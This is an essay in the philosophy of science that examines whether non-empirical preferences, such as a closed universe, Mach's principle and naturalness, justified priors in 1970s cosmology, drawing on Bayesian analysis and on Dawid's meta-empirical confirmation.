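Independence from the favoured hypothesis guards against ad hoc assumptions, which are added only to rescue a theory or make it fit. Ferreira and colleagues point out that theorists can nearly always accommodate data this way, so a good fit may reflect little more than the theorists' ingenuity. On a common account, an assumption is ad hoc if no independent evidence supports it. The philosopher Samuel Schindler instead defends a coherentist account. Roughly, an assumption introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither that theory nor the accepted background theories give any reason to believe it.

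Einstein introduced closure to save Mach's principle, after his attempt to find suitable boundary conditions had failed. On Schindler's account, whether this was ad hoc depends on whether Einstein's other beliefs gave him a reason to expect closed space. In 1917 they did, because he believed in a static universe, which any evenly spread matter closes. They no longer did after the expansion was discovered, so the assumption went from reasonably coherent in 1917 to close to ad hoc by the 1930s. Antoniou and Fay suspect that Wheeler still had the static model in mind when he introduced closure to his class in 1953, until his students asked about the expansion.

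The early date of Einstein's argument thus helps Allzén less than it seems to. It shows that Einstein did not propose a closed universe to support halos, but a cosmologist in 1974 no longer had all of Einstein's reasons for favoring one.

Allzén seems to want the motivation to come from inside the framework, since he asks for one "within an established modeling context". Mach's principle does not clearly meet this requirement. Einstein and Wheeler used it to choose among the solutions of general relativity, but Sciama at first thought it was a reason to replace the theory, which allows a body to have inertia in an otherwise empty universe. He visited Einstein two weeks before Einstein's death in 1955 and, by his own account, said he had come to defend "your former self against your later self". Dicke and Carl Brans objected to the same empty solutions and published a rival theory of gravity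 in 1961. Since some physicists used the principle to argue against general relativity, it is not simply part of the theory, and anyone who uses it to argue for closed space has to defend it separately.

A motivation could be independent in all of these ways and still be worthless. Someone who dreamed in 1950 that space was closed would not have been influenced by the data on galaxies, by halos or by general relativity. The condition must also require the motivation to be a reason to think the preference is true, which here means a reason to expect a universe of at least the critical density.

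### Checking the philosophical arguments

Einstein and Wheeler's argument rests on the factual claim that matter alone determines inertia, and can do so only if space is closed. Hermann Weyl had questioned whether general relativity could even express the first part of this claim. He presented his objections in a 1924 dialogue between the characters Petrus and Paulus, which Wheeler read in April 1953.

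In Newton's physics, motion relative to other bodies at least has a clear meaning. One can imagine a rigid framework stretching from the earth to a star and ask whether the star moves along it. General relativity has no such frameworks. To compare the velocities of two distant bodies in curved spacetime, one has to carry one velocity across to the other body, and the result depends on the route. Weyl concluded that the relative motion of separate bodies is "just as untenable" a concept as the absolute motion of one. A physicist can avoid this problem by including the gravitational field between the bodies, but then inertia depends on the field as well as on matter, and Mach's idea loses much of its point.

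Wheeler also noted Weyl's view that Mach's principle is "pure speculation until we can observe the universe as a whole". Weyl was not hostile to the principle, and Antoniou and Fay describe the dialogue as highly sympathetic to it. His objections don't show that space is open, but they leave the case for closure dependent on a disputed and unproved reading of general relativity, which is a weak reason to raise one's estimate of the universe's density.

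Sciama's argument for a flat universe fared worse, because he and his colleagues made it precise enough to check. In his 1953 paper he promised a sequel that would recover the result in a full theory of gravity. The sequel, written with Peter Waylen and Robert Gilman, appeared in 1969 and rewrote Einstein's own equations in a form suited to Mach's principle. Gilman then applied the method to cosmology, and the special density disappeared. At a meeting in Paris in 1973, the physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard asked Sciama whether the approach gave a precise value for the ratio of the universe's mass to its size. "Unfortunately not", Sciama replied, because all the standard expanding models turned out to be Machian whatever their density.

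This happened a year before the two papers on halos. Sciama had turned a philosophical preference into a calculation, and he could tell without making observations that the preference had lost most of its support. He didn't give it up entirely, and in 1978 he admitted to a "secret hope" that the flat model might still turn out to be right.

Dicke's argument starts from better physics, since a slightly curved universe does become more curved as it expands, as long as matter or radiation dominates. But to conclude that a curved universe is implausible, one also has to know how probable different starting conditions were. This requires a measure, which is a rule for comparing the sizes of sets of possible universes. Antoniou and Fay find no well-defined measure in Dicke's writings. They draw on criticisms that John Earman and Jesús Mosterín, and later C. D. McCoy, made of similar reasoning about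 inflation.

The choice of measure can drastically change the result. If Ω is 0.1 today, it differed from 1 by roughly one part in 10¹⁶ when the lightest elements formed. If every departure from flatness between 0 and 1 was equally likely at that time, the chance of one that small or smaller is 10⁻¹⁶. If instead every power of ten between 10⁻³² and 1 was equally likely, the chance is a half. The lower limit of 10⁻³² is arbitrary, but without some limit the range of powers is infinite and gives no probabilities. Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart derived a more natural measure from the equations of the theory in 1987, but its total is also infinite.

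*Archive for Norton's Dome*, a collection of posts from a cosmology blog, points out that all Friedmann models begin with Ω arbitrarily close to 1, including those that later move far away from it. One could therefore ask how long a universe stays near flatness instead of how it began. A closed universe of matter has an Ω below 10 for about 60% of the time it spends expanding, so an observer at a random moment should not be surprised to find a moderate value. Phillip Helbig reviewed arguments of this general kind against the flatness problem in 2021. This one does not work for an open universe, though, because an open universe expands forever and has no finite lifetime from which to pick a random moment. Dicke's coincidence remains odd in that case, even if nobody can say how improbable it is.

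In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) describes a mistake that Dicke's argument seems to contain. Someone who has no evidence about a long list of possibilities has no reason to believe any of them. If she gives each the same small probability, she will become almost certain that the truth is somewhere in any large part of the list, even though she has no evidence for this. Similarly, not knowing how the universe began is not evidence against a finely balanced expansion.

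Inflation would have provided the missing fact, but Guth did not propose it until several years after the halo papers.

### What the measurements suggested in 1974

Cosmologists also had empirical arguments about the density, and these pointed in opposite directions.

The evidence for a low density came from deuterium, since a denser early universe would have left less of it. Stars destroy deuterium, and cosmologists knew of no good way for much of it to have formed later. The amount between the stars today is therefore a minimum for the original amount, which sets a maximum for the density. John Rogerson and Donald York measured deuterium toward the star Beta Centauri in 1973. Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil took this kind of evidence to suggest an Ω of only about 0.01.

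The evidence for a high density came from Peebles's argument about the growth of structure. In a flat universe of matter, small differences in density grow in proportion to the scale factor. The microwave background was emitted when the universe was about a thousandth of its present size, so the differences would have grown about a thousandfold since. In an open universe, growth almost stops once curvature dominates the expansion, and for an Ω of 0.1 the total growth is only about 190-fold. The early differences would then have had to be about five times as large to produce today's galaxies and clusters, and they should have left stronger marks on the microwave background, where observers had not yet found any unevenness.

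Both arguments rest on assumptions that scientists could state and investigate. The deuterium argument limits only ordinary matter, made of protons and neutrons, while the growth argument depends on the assumption that galaxies formed from small differences in density through gravity. They conflict only if all matter is ordinary. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the case for a different kind of matter became very compelling once better limits on the unevenness of the microwave background showed that ordinary matter alone could not explain the structure seen today. Peebles made that argument in 1982. Cosmologists resolved the conflict by examining an assumption about the composition of matter, much as Norton would recommend. The growth argument's estimate was also too high, since matter turned out to supply less than a third of the critical density.

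The preference for a dense universe may therefore have been only partly non-empirical in 1974. Allzén concedes that the Princeton paper did not present closure as a purely non-empirical preference. The extent also varied from person to person. Wheeler's preference in 1953 was almost entirely philosophical, since he put Mach's principle before the measured density, whereas Peebles could draw on both Dicke's coincidences and his own work on how structure grows.

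The earlier invented numbers give an idea of how much the philosophical part had to contribute. Suppose the deuterium and growth arguments roughly cancel out, leaving a cosmologist 50% sure that the universe reaches the critical density. Her prior for halos is then

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The cosmologist in the original example had a prior of 0.46 because she was 90% sure of closure. Raising her confidence from 50% to 90% would require Mach's principle and Dicke's coincidences together to be as strong as evidence with a Bayes factor of 9, which seems far too generous given the objections to them. A cosmologist who knew the empirical arguments could defend a somewhat higher prior than a sceptical astronomer, but most of the difference would have to come from the growth of structure.

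### Commitments that come before the facts

Norton's theory has a difficulty of its own, because the facts behind an inference usually come from earlier inferences. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, illustrates this with one of Norton's examples. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can infer that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally share a melting point. She cannot infer the same about wax, which has no fixed melting point. But chemists had to learn that samples of an element share a melting point from other samples, using still earlier facts. Norton replies that anyone who traces the chain back is simply uncovering the history of science.

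Some critics doubt that there are always earlier facts to find, because people sometimes appear to reason well without any local facts to rely on. Richard Dawid argued that Norton's material theory of induction rules out an induction that seems good. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton against this argument.

The best reply on behalf of non-empirical commitments is the philosopher Michael Friedman's argument in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001) that some principles are constitutive, meaning that scientists need them before they can test a theory's other claims. For example, Newton's law of gravity describes a force, so nobody can test it without the laws of motion, which connect force with acceleration and specify what counts as unaccelerated motion. In general relativity, Friedman gave this role to the mathematics of curved spaces and to the principle of equivalence,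 which identifies the paths of freely falling bodies with the straightest possible paths through spacetime. Scientists can give up such principles, as they did when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, but they cannot test them as they test ordinary hypotheses, because the tests already depend on them.

If Friedman is right, some commitments are legitimate even though scientists did not first infer them from local facts, but closure does not seem to be one of them. An astronomer can estimate the density of the universe without assuming that space is closed, and the estimate can be above or below the critical density. Gott and his colleagues did this in 1974, using the same theory of gravity as Wheeler, and concluded that space is open. Their conclusion made sense within that theory, even though it might have been wrong. The cosmological principle is a better candidate, because without it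 there may be no single density or curvature to measure.

Wheeler came close to giving closure a constitutive role when he counted it as part of Einstein's theory. He hoped it would complete the theory by letting matter determine geometry uniquely. But Einstein's equations also make definite predictions about open universes, and astronomers can test those predictions without adding closure to the theory. Closure was a further claim about the universe, which astronomers could hope to check by measuring the universe's density.

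## Whether a record of past success supports a preference

A preference supported by few facts might still deserve some trust because of its history. If scientists who insisted on a certain kind of theory have usually been right, that record is roughly the sort of fact Norton and Sober ask for, and a reason to expect such scientists to be right again. Allzén's second condition relies on this idea, since it requires a record of joining separate phenomena into a supported framework. In a footnote, Allzén compares his account with the work of the philosopher Richard Dawid, who has given the fullest defence of this kind of reasoning. Dawid's main example is string theory.

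### Three arguments from the state of research

Dawid starts from the number of theories that could account for the same data. If there are many, the one scientists have found is probably not the right one. If there are few, it has a good chance. Nobody can count theories that nobody has thought of, but Dawid argues that some observations about research are more likely when few exist. He calls the resulting arguments meta-empirical, because they rely on observations about the research and not on anything the theory predicts. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid, in *MOND and meta-empirical theory assessment*, describe three:

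1. The no-alternatives argument: scientists have looked hard for another theory that meets their requirements and have not found one.
2. The argument from unexpected explanation: a theory explains much more than its inventors built it to explain. If only a few theories are possible, each will tend to solve several problems.
3. The meta-inductive argument: earlier theories in the field that had one or both of these advantages usually went on to pass experimental tests.

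Each of these arguments is weak alone. Scientists may have failed to find an alternative because they were not clever or diligent enough. A theory may explain unexpected things because of some deeper principle that it shares with rivals nobody has thought of. And the earlier theories may have differed from the new one in ways that matter. Dawid thinks the arguments are much stronger together because, for example, a good record makes it less likely that scientists in the field are bad at finding theories.

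### What a failed search can prove

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search can make a theory more probable. Let T be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F the fact that nobody has found an alternative. Let Y be the number of alternatives that meet the field's theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions. D stands for the difficulty of the problem, including any limits on the scientists' abilities and resources. The proof needs five assumptions:

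1. For someone who knows Y, F provides no further information about T.
2. D and Y are independent.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make T more likely.
5. For at least two possible values of Y, the smaller one makes T more likely and, at some level of difficulty, also makes F more likely.

Write y_i for the probability of exactly i alternatives, d_j for the probability of difficulty j, t_i for the probability of T given i alternatives, and f_ij for the probability of F given both. Then

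Pr(T, F) − Pr(T) Pr(F) = ½ Σ d_j y_i y_k (t_i − t_k)(f_ij − f_kj)

where the sum runs over all i, j and k. By assumptions 3 and 4, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. By assumption 5, at least one term is positive. So F raises the probability of T. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided she is not certain of it. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version that does not need the second assumption.

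The theorem does not give the size of the increase. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many, and has an 80% chance of being right in the first case and 20% in the second. If there are no alternatives, a search for them is bound to fail. If there are many, it fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% when it is hard, and easy and hard problems are equally likely. A failed search then raises the probability of the theory from 0.5 to 0.60, but it raises the probability that the problem is hard slightly more, to 0.63.

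Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that scientists can use their field's record to estimate the number of alternatives. If similar theories have done well, there were probably few alternatives to them, and perhaps there are few to the new one. Suppose this makes scientists 80% sure that the new theory has no alternatives. The theory's probability is then 0.68 before the search for alternatives and 0.73 after the search finds none. The record has added 0.18 and the search only 0.05, so choosing the right record matters a great deal.

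### Critics and replies

Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it cannot convince anyone who is not already persuaded. The fifth assumption is already that the number of alternatives affects both the search and the theory's chances, and someone who accepts this has accepted most of what the argument needs. Dawid and colleagues reply to a different sceptic, who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives, and call that position dogmatic. That seems fair, but a sceptic need not be certain. In the example above, someone who is 99% sure that there are many alternatives raises her confidence in the theory only from 0.206 to 0.212.

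In a related criticism, the philosopher Tushar Menon argued that the no-alternatives argument is significant only for someone who has gerrymandered the prior probabilities for the number of alternatives, adjusting them in an implausible way. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the priors it needs are plausible in a successful research field. This may be right for some fields, but it again makes the argument depend mostly on the field's record of success.

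Carlo Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, thinks that relying too much on non-empirical evidence makes science less reliable, and cites string theory as an example. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues instead that his account gives scientists a reason to pursue rival research programmes. This follows from his argument, since a failed search for alternatives means little if hardly anyone was searching. The meta-inductive argument may also count the same successes twice. If a new theory extends an old one, the old theory's successes already support the new theory in the ordinary way, before anyone treats them as a track record.

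In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) argues that the reliable non-empirical arguments for a theory are those that resemble empirical confirmation in their structure. A failed search for alternative theories meets this standard fairly well, because people observed the failure and the search could have turned out differently. The wish for a closed universe is not an observation. Its supporters also could not use the no-alternatives argument, because cosmologists already knew the two alternatives, flat and open space.

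### A test on modified gravity

In 2022 De Baerdemaeker and Dawid applied the scheme to MOND, Milgrom's modification of Newton's laws, whose supporters often defend it on philosophical grounds. MOND changes the laws where accelerations are far below a constant a₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. In that range a body's acceleration a obeys a²/a₀ = GM/r², where M is the visible mass of the galaxy. Since a body in a circular orbit has a = v²/r, the distance cancels and

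v⁴ = GMa₀

Orbital speeds therefore stay level without dark matter, which is what Milgrom wanted. But the formula also links orbital speed to a galaxy's visible mass. A galaxy of 100 billion solar masses should have a speed of about 200 km/s, and one with a sixteenth of that mass should have half the speed. Astronomers have since found that real galaxies follow this relation closely. The standard theory, in which most of a galaxy's mass is dark, does not obviously predict it.

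De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reconstruct the case for MOND as two no-alternatives arguments and one from unexpected explanation, and reject all three.

The first no-alternatives argument excludes dark matter as unfalsifiable, because physicists can always propose another particle if one does not turn up. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reply that a theory might be unfalsifiable in principle, because it could fit any data, or only for now, because nobody yet knows enough to derive sharp predictions from it. MOND's defenders show at most that dark matter is unfalsifiable for now. This gap in present knowledge does not make dark matter less likely to exist.

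The second excludes dark matter because simulations reproduce the relation between speed and visible mass only after someone adjusts them. But a simple law may fail to explain a regularity that emerges from complicated processes, such as star formation and supernovae. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid consider the demand for a direct derivation a matter of personal taste, since there is no reason to expect the correct theory to satisfy it.

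Their objection to the argument from unexpected explanation is more surprising. They accept that MOND predicted the relation, but argue that on Dawid's account a successful new prediction matters because it suggests that few unknown theories remain. The number of unknown theories is the same whether one prefers MOND or dark matter, so the novelty of the prediction favours neither. They still count the agreement with the data as ordinary evidence for MOND, and call it the strongest argument for the theory.

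This last argument may give too little weight to novelty. A supporter of MOND could say that Milgrom had no chance to adjust his formula to later data, while the simulators did, and that a theory with room for adjustment deserves less credit for fitting the data. But this objection concerns how wide a range of results the standard theory's predictions cover, so it belongs with the ordinary evidence, where De Baerdemaeker and Dawid allow for it.

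Their main lesson is that a requirement supports whatever satisfies it only if scientists have strong reasons to think that the correct theory satisfies it too. For example, a cosmologist who considers only closed models will find that they need a great deal of unseen matter, but this gives her no reason to believe in the matter unless she has a reason to think that the universe is closed, which a track record could provide.

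### How scientists learn what to find beautiful

In a 1996 book on beauty and scientific revolutions, the philosopher James McAllister proposed that scientists' tastes are a kind of track record, because a community gives weight to an aesthetic feature in proportion to the success of the theories that have had it. He called this the aesthetic induction. If several theories with a certain symmetry succeed, scientists begin to find that symmetry beautiful and to expect it of new theories. The physicist Steven Weinberg similarly treated a physicist's taste as an instrument trained by past successes, according to *What Naturalness Measures* (Profumo 2026).

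McAllister's account also explains why taste can mislead. Because taste follows success, it is always somewhat out of date, and a successful new theory may lack the features that scientists have learned to admire. Astronomers had long expected circular motion in the heavens when Kepler proposed elliptical orbits, and many physicists disliked quantum theory because it was neither deterministic nor easy to picture. Kepler's own sense of beauty also misled him. As Profumo recounts, he first derived the spacing of the planets, wrongly, from the five regular solids nested inside one another. McAllister thought that taste could become a reliable guide if some aesthetic feature does go with empirical success, but scientists have to find out whether one does.

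The preference for a closed universe fits this account poorly. By the 1930s, Einstein's static model was the only closed model that had been seriously tested against evidence, and it failed. The philosopher Theo Kuipers later connected McAllister's idea with the psychological finding that people come to like what they see often. That finding may describe Wheeler's students better, because they learned relativity from a teacher who treated closed space as part of the theory.

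### Whose record counts

In his December draft, Allzén writes that the cosmologists' prior was anchored in an "already successful relativistic hot Big Bang framework". The framework was successful, but its successes did not favor a closed universe over an open one. General relativity had explained Mercury's orbit and predicted how much the sun bends starlight. The hot big bang accounted for the microwave background and the large amount of helium in the universe.

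Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. If a theory implies an observation, so does the theory combined with any other claim. Starlight that bends by the predicted amount therefore supports general relativity, but it also seems to support the combined claim that general relativity is true and Julius Caesar was left-handed. Bayesians usually accept that the observation makes the combined claim more probable, but add that it doesn't make the irrelevant part more probable.

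Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a probability of 0.5, and thinks that if it is true, space is as likely to be closed as not. The theory implies a certain observation, which has a probability of 0.25 if the theory is false. The observation then has these effects:

| Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General relativity is true | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| It is true and space is closed | 0.25 | 0.40 |
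| It is true and space is not closed | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Space is closed, assuming general relativity | 0.50 | 0.50 |

General relativity combined with closed space has gained support, but so has general relativity combined with space that is not closed. The Bayes factor is 4 for general relativity and only 2 for either combination. A cosmologist who looked only at the second row could easily believe that relativity's successes had supported a closed universe.

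An added claim earns credit of its own only if it helped to produce the success. Dawid and colleagues give the example of the Higgs boson. Before its discovery, physicists were confident in the general mechanism that gives particles their mass, because nobody had found another that fitted the data, but they were much less confident in any particular version of it. Their record supported the principle that the versions shared, not the details on which they differed. In cosmology, the successful principle was that general relativity describes an expanding and roughly even universe, and closed, flat and open space were versions of it.

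Allzén could cite Einstein's 1917 model as a past success for closure, since it started relativistic cosmology and depended on a closed space. However, Alexander Friedmann published expanding models with closed space in 1922 and with negatively curved space in 1924, and cosmologists kept the even distribution of matter but no longer assumed that space was closed. Mach's principle has a better claim to past success, since it helped to guide Einstein towards general relativity. But that was a success in discovery, and the finished theory allows the empty universes that the principle was supposed to exclude.

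Cosmologists' philosophical preferences had a mixed record by 1974. Einstein's static universe had failed, and so had the steady-state theory, which Bondi and Thomas Gold based on the idea that the universe should look the same at all times as well as in all places. The assumption that it looks the same in all places had done well. This list is too short to support a precise estimate of how often such preferences succeed, and it does not show that they were usually right. It is also not obvious that these preferences belong in one group, and a cosmologist who can choose the group freely can give almost any preference a good record.

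### A preference that earned its record

The cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is even on large scales, passes the test that closure fails, because it does work in the inferences that succeeded. For example, it restricts how galaxies can move. Let v(r) be the velocity of a galaxy at position r, as seen from our own. If observers in every galaxy are to see the same pattern, then for any two galaxies B and C

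v(r_C − r_B) = v(r_C) − v(r_B)

If the pattern is also smooth and the same in all directions, the only solution is v = Hr, so galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distances. Hubble reported this relation in 1929, three years before Milne stated the principle, so the principle did not predict it. But the principle helped explain the relation, and without it the Friedmann equation would not follow from general relativity.

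Stronger tests came later. The microwave background, discovered in 1965, has the same temperature in every direction to within about one part in 100,000, once astronomers subtract the effect of the solar system's motion. Showing that the universe is also the same at every distance is harder, because we see more distant galaxies as they were longer ago. Astronomers can test this by counting the galaxies in ever larger spheres. If galaxies are evenly spread, the number grows as the cube of the radius. In 2012 Morag Scrimgeour and colleagues found that the counts came within 1% of this beyond a radius of roughly 300 million light years.

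The principle now faces a serious anomaly. The solar system moves at about 370 km/s relative to the microwave background, which makes the sky slightly hotter in the direction of travel. The same motion should make distant sources look brighter and more crowded together in that direction. In 1984 George Ellis and John Baldwin calculated the size of this difference, known as the dipole, as a fraction of the average count:

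d = [2 + x(1 + α)] v/c

Here x measures how quickly the number of sources grows as a survey includes fainter ones, and α describes how their brightness changes with wavelength. In 2021 Nathan Secrest and colleagues tested the formula on about 1.4 million quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. With x around 1.7 and α around 1.26, the dipole should have been about 0.7%. They measured 1.55%, in roughly the expected direction.

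In 2025 Lukas Böhme and colleagues combined three surveys of radio sources and found a dipole about 3.7 times as large as expected, a discrepancy of more than five standard deviations. Secrest and several co-authors reviewed the evidence that year and considered it a serious challenge to the standard model of cosmology. However, in 2024 Vasudev Mittal, Oliver Oayda and Geraint Lewis analysed a different quasar catalogue and found that its dipole agreed with the microwave background after they removed contaminated regions near the plane of the Milky Way. Errors in the catalogues could still explain the excess. If they do not, matter and radiation do not share a state of rest on the largest scales, and the principle is at best an approximation.

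The history of the principle also raises a difficulty for Allzén's second condition. In the 1930s the principle had only just begun to join phenomena into a supported framework, so it had no long record of doing so. If cosmologists had required such a record before letting it limit their models, they would have had to exclude Allzén's own example of how well a non-empirical constraint can work. He could answer that the principle was merely a heuristic at first and became a legitimate constraint as the evidence came in. This is sensible, but it concedes to the pursuit view that philosophical appeal alone justified only working with the principle. It also implies that closure was still only a heuristic in 1974, since it did not yet have comparable support.

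### Naturalness, a good record that misled

Particle physicists have relied on a different preference, called naturalness. Roughly, they distrust a theory that matches observed values only because large, apparently unrelated contributions happen to cancel. This preference had some success. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a fourth quark, charm, to explain why certain decays of particles called kaons are so rare. Two kinds of neutral kaon differ very slightly in mass. Without charm, the calculated difference grows with the square of the energy up to which the theory holds, and exceeds the measured difference at about 2 GeV (a GeV is roughly the mass of a proton). Something new should therefore appear below that energy. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the kaons to estimate charm's mass at around 1.5 GeV, and experimenters found particles containing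 charm later that year.

Many physicists applied the same reasoning to the Higgs boson. By a common estimate, known particles shift its mass by about a fifth of the energy up to which the theory holds, so if the theory holds up to 5,000 GeV, the shift is about 1,000 GeV. The Higgs has a mass of 125 GeV, and because the squares of the masses add, other contributions would have to cancel the shift to about one part in 60. Supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a partner, would remove the need for this cancellation if the partners were light enough. Many physicists therefore expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partners. It found the Higgs in 2012 but none of the partners. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid cite this as a no-alternatives argument that failed because it assumed that the right theory had to solve the fine-tuning problem.

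Naturalness arguably met all three of Allzén's conditions. It came from an established framework, it had at least one impressive success, and many physicists treated the collider as a test of it. Physicists who relied on it were not necessarily unreasonable, since a well-supported expectation can still be wrong. But its record of success was weaker than it looked. Glashow and his colleagues had proposed charm for a more specific reason, and physicists often presented the kaon calculation as a triumph of naturalness only later. They also counted older cases, such as the positron, that nobody had used naturalness to predict.

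Profumo argues that physicists have used one word for at least three ideas:

- A small quantity is natural if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetrical, because the symmetry then keeps it small. The mass of the electron is an example.
- A theory is natural if what happens at low energies does not depend sensitively on unknown physics at high energies.
- A theory is natural if a numerical measure of its fine-tuning is below some threshold.

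The numerical measure is the least secure of these. It is usually the percentage by which an observable quantity changes when a parameter changes by 1%, and it depends on which parameter is chosen. If a quantity is proportional to e^(−p) and p is 50, the measure is 50 for a physicist who treats p as the basic parameter and 1 for a physicist who uses q = e^(−p). The prediction is the same, but the first physicist calls it badly tuned and the second calls it natural. Profumo thinks the general form of the dependence, such as a power law or an exponential, is more objective than the number. But the form also depends on the parameter, since replacing p with q turns an exponential into a straight line, so physicists need a rule that excludes such changes.

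The kaon argument for charm concerned sensitivity to physics at higher energies, so its success supports the second idea but gives little support to a numerical threshold. Profumo accepts that the second idea is well grounded for the Higgs, although the expectation it led to there was not met. He denies that it is equally well grounded for the cosmological constant. The calculated value of the constant exceeds the observed one by up to 120 powers of ten, but the calculation depends on how gravity behaves at energies where no reliable theory is available. Physicists were therefore most confident in naturalness in the case where its record was least relevant. Cosmologists who relied on general relativity's successes to support a closed universe made a similar mistake, although their preference had no past success comparable to the prediction of charm.

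### What hindsight can show

Allzén's December draft adds another kind of record, what later happened to the preference itself. He writes that the cosmologists' prior "wasn't simply washed out", because it agreed with what astronomers later found. But strong enough evidence washes out a prior whether it was right or wrong. If the hypothesis is true, the astronomer and the cosmologist both end with confidence near 1, and we can no longer tell from that who started closer to the truth.

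Later evidence supported the halos, but not the critical density of matter that had made cosmologists readier to expect them. A false belief had led to a true one, but that doesn't make the false belief a better guide. Similarly, a horoscope that leads someone to expect rain is no better a forecast because it happens to rain.

Even so, a past result is evidence about the reliability of the method, though a single result is weak evidence about whether one person's reasoning was sound. Suppose a certain kind of preference is either reliable, and right 80% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. A sceptic gives it a 20% chance of being reliable. One success has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and raises this to about 29%. One failure has a Bayes factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If she counts halos as a success and the density of matter as a failure, she ends at about 14%. From the same 20% start,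 ten successes in a row would raise her confidence to about 96%.

These numbers depend on her counting every case, including preferences that led nowhere. This is difficult because people remember the bold expectations that came true and forget many of the others. The same problem affects arguments for dark matter today. *Dark Matter* (Allzén, 2024) observes that after more than 30 years of failing to detect dark matter particles, physicists have turned to philosophical arguments and historical narratives to support the hypothesis. An astronomer who appeals to Neptune, an unseen planet that turned out to exist, also has to count Vulcan, which was predicted but does not exist.

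## What it takes to hold a preference open to revision

Under Allzén's third condition, scientists who let a non-empirical preference limit the theories they take seriously must treat that preference as defeasible, which means that some evidence or argument could lead them to abandon it. Astronomers looked for the hypothetical planet Vulcan for decades, but they were likewise willing to give it up once general relativity explained Mercury's orbit.

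Hardly any scientist admits to being dogmatic, so the condition is only useful if we can distinguish people who would change their minds from people who merely say they would. The test can be formal, using probabilities, or practical, looking at what people do when their preference faces problems.

### Leaving room for rivals

The simplest formal requirement is that nobody should give a hypothesis a prior probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone shows it to be false or true. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by other terms, so a hypothesis that starts at 0 stays there whatever the evidence, and its negation stays at 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

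This rule is too easy to satisfy. A cosmologist who gives an open universe a one-in-a-million chance obeys it, but she would need six independent findings, each favouring an open universe by a Bayes factor of 10, to reach even odds.

Like Howson and Urbach, personalists require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the probability calculus. In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a stricter view, which he called tempered personalism. On this view, a scientist should also give every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior probability high enough that the observations she can foresee could make it the most probable one.

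Suppose the best survey anyone can plan could produce a Bayes factor of 50 in favour of an open universe. A cosmologist who is 90% sure that space is closed could then end up 85% sure that it is open, so she passes Shimony's test. If she started out 99% sure that space is closed, the same result would leave her only 34% sure that it is open, and she would fail. With that same 99% confidence, she would pass if someone designed a survey that could produce a Bayes factor of 200, so under this test the same confidence can be dogmatic at one time and acceptable later.

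Shimony's rule applies only to hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and people can disagree about which those are. In 1974 an astronomer could have given open and closed universes a fair chance and still ignored the possibility that Newton's law of gravity fails at long distances.

### When opinions converge

Personalists often answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by citing convergence theorems, which prove that people with different priors will come to agree if they keep learning the same evidence. Suppose a cosmologist is 90% sure that the universe reaches the critical density and an astronomer is 25% sure. Both then learn of five independent observations, each three times as probable if the density is lower. The cosmologist's confidence drops to about 4% and the astronomer's to about 0.1%, but a colleague who started at 100% remains at 100%.

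David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general version in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for all possible sequences of observations, and let e₁, …, eₙ be the observations so far. If P and Q give a probability of zero to exactly the same events, then, with probability 1, the largest difference

|P(A | e₁, …, eₙ) − Q(A | e₁, …, eₙ)|

shrinks to zero as n grows, where A can be any event that the complete sequence of observations would settle. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved that, under further conditions, these opinions also converge on the truth.

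Even two people who seem open-minded can easily break the requirement that they rule out the same events. A cosmologist might give a 50% chance to exactly flat space and spread the rest over other values of the curvature Ω_k. Her colleague might spread all his confidence smoothly over the values from −1 to 1, which gives each exact value, including zero, a probability of zero. If space is exactly flat, increasingly precise measurements will make her almost certain of it. He will become sure that Ω_k is extremely close to zero, but he will still give exact flatness a probability of zero. Their predictions for the next survey will converge even though they completely disagree about whether space is exactly flat.

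The same thing can happen when people disagree about what the evidence means. If one astronomer is certain the galaxies in clusters have settled into stable groups, and another is certain they have not, more measurements of the galaxies' speeds need not bring the two astronomers closer to agreement on dark matter. Allzén thinks cosmologists and astronomers disagreed in 1974 partly about whether facts about spiral galaxies could bear on clusters. The theorem applies to that disagreement only if each side gave the other's view some chance of being right.

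The guarantee of convergence "with probability 1" is also weaker than it sounds, because the probability is the reasoners' own. They are certain that they will converge, but they could both be wrong.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. Cosmologists had no good measurement of the total density until 2000, and early evidence can even move two people's opinions further apart. Cosmologists can also observe only part of one universe. Its density varies by about one part in 100,000 even on very large scales, so they could never tell a curvature much smaller than that from an ordinary fluctuation.

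Convergence therefore shows only that a cosmologist's prior in 1974 would probably matter less in the end if she and her critics left enough possibilities open. It doesn't show that she was entitled to that prior.

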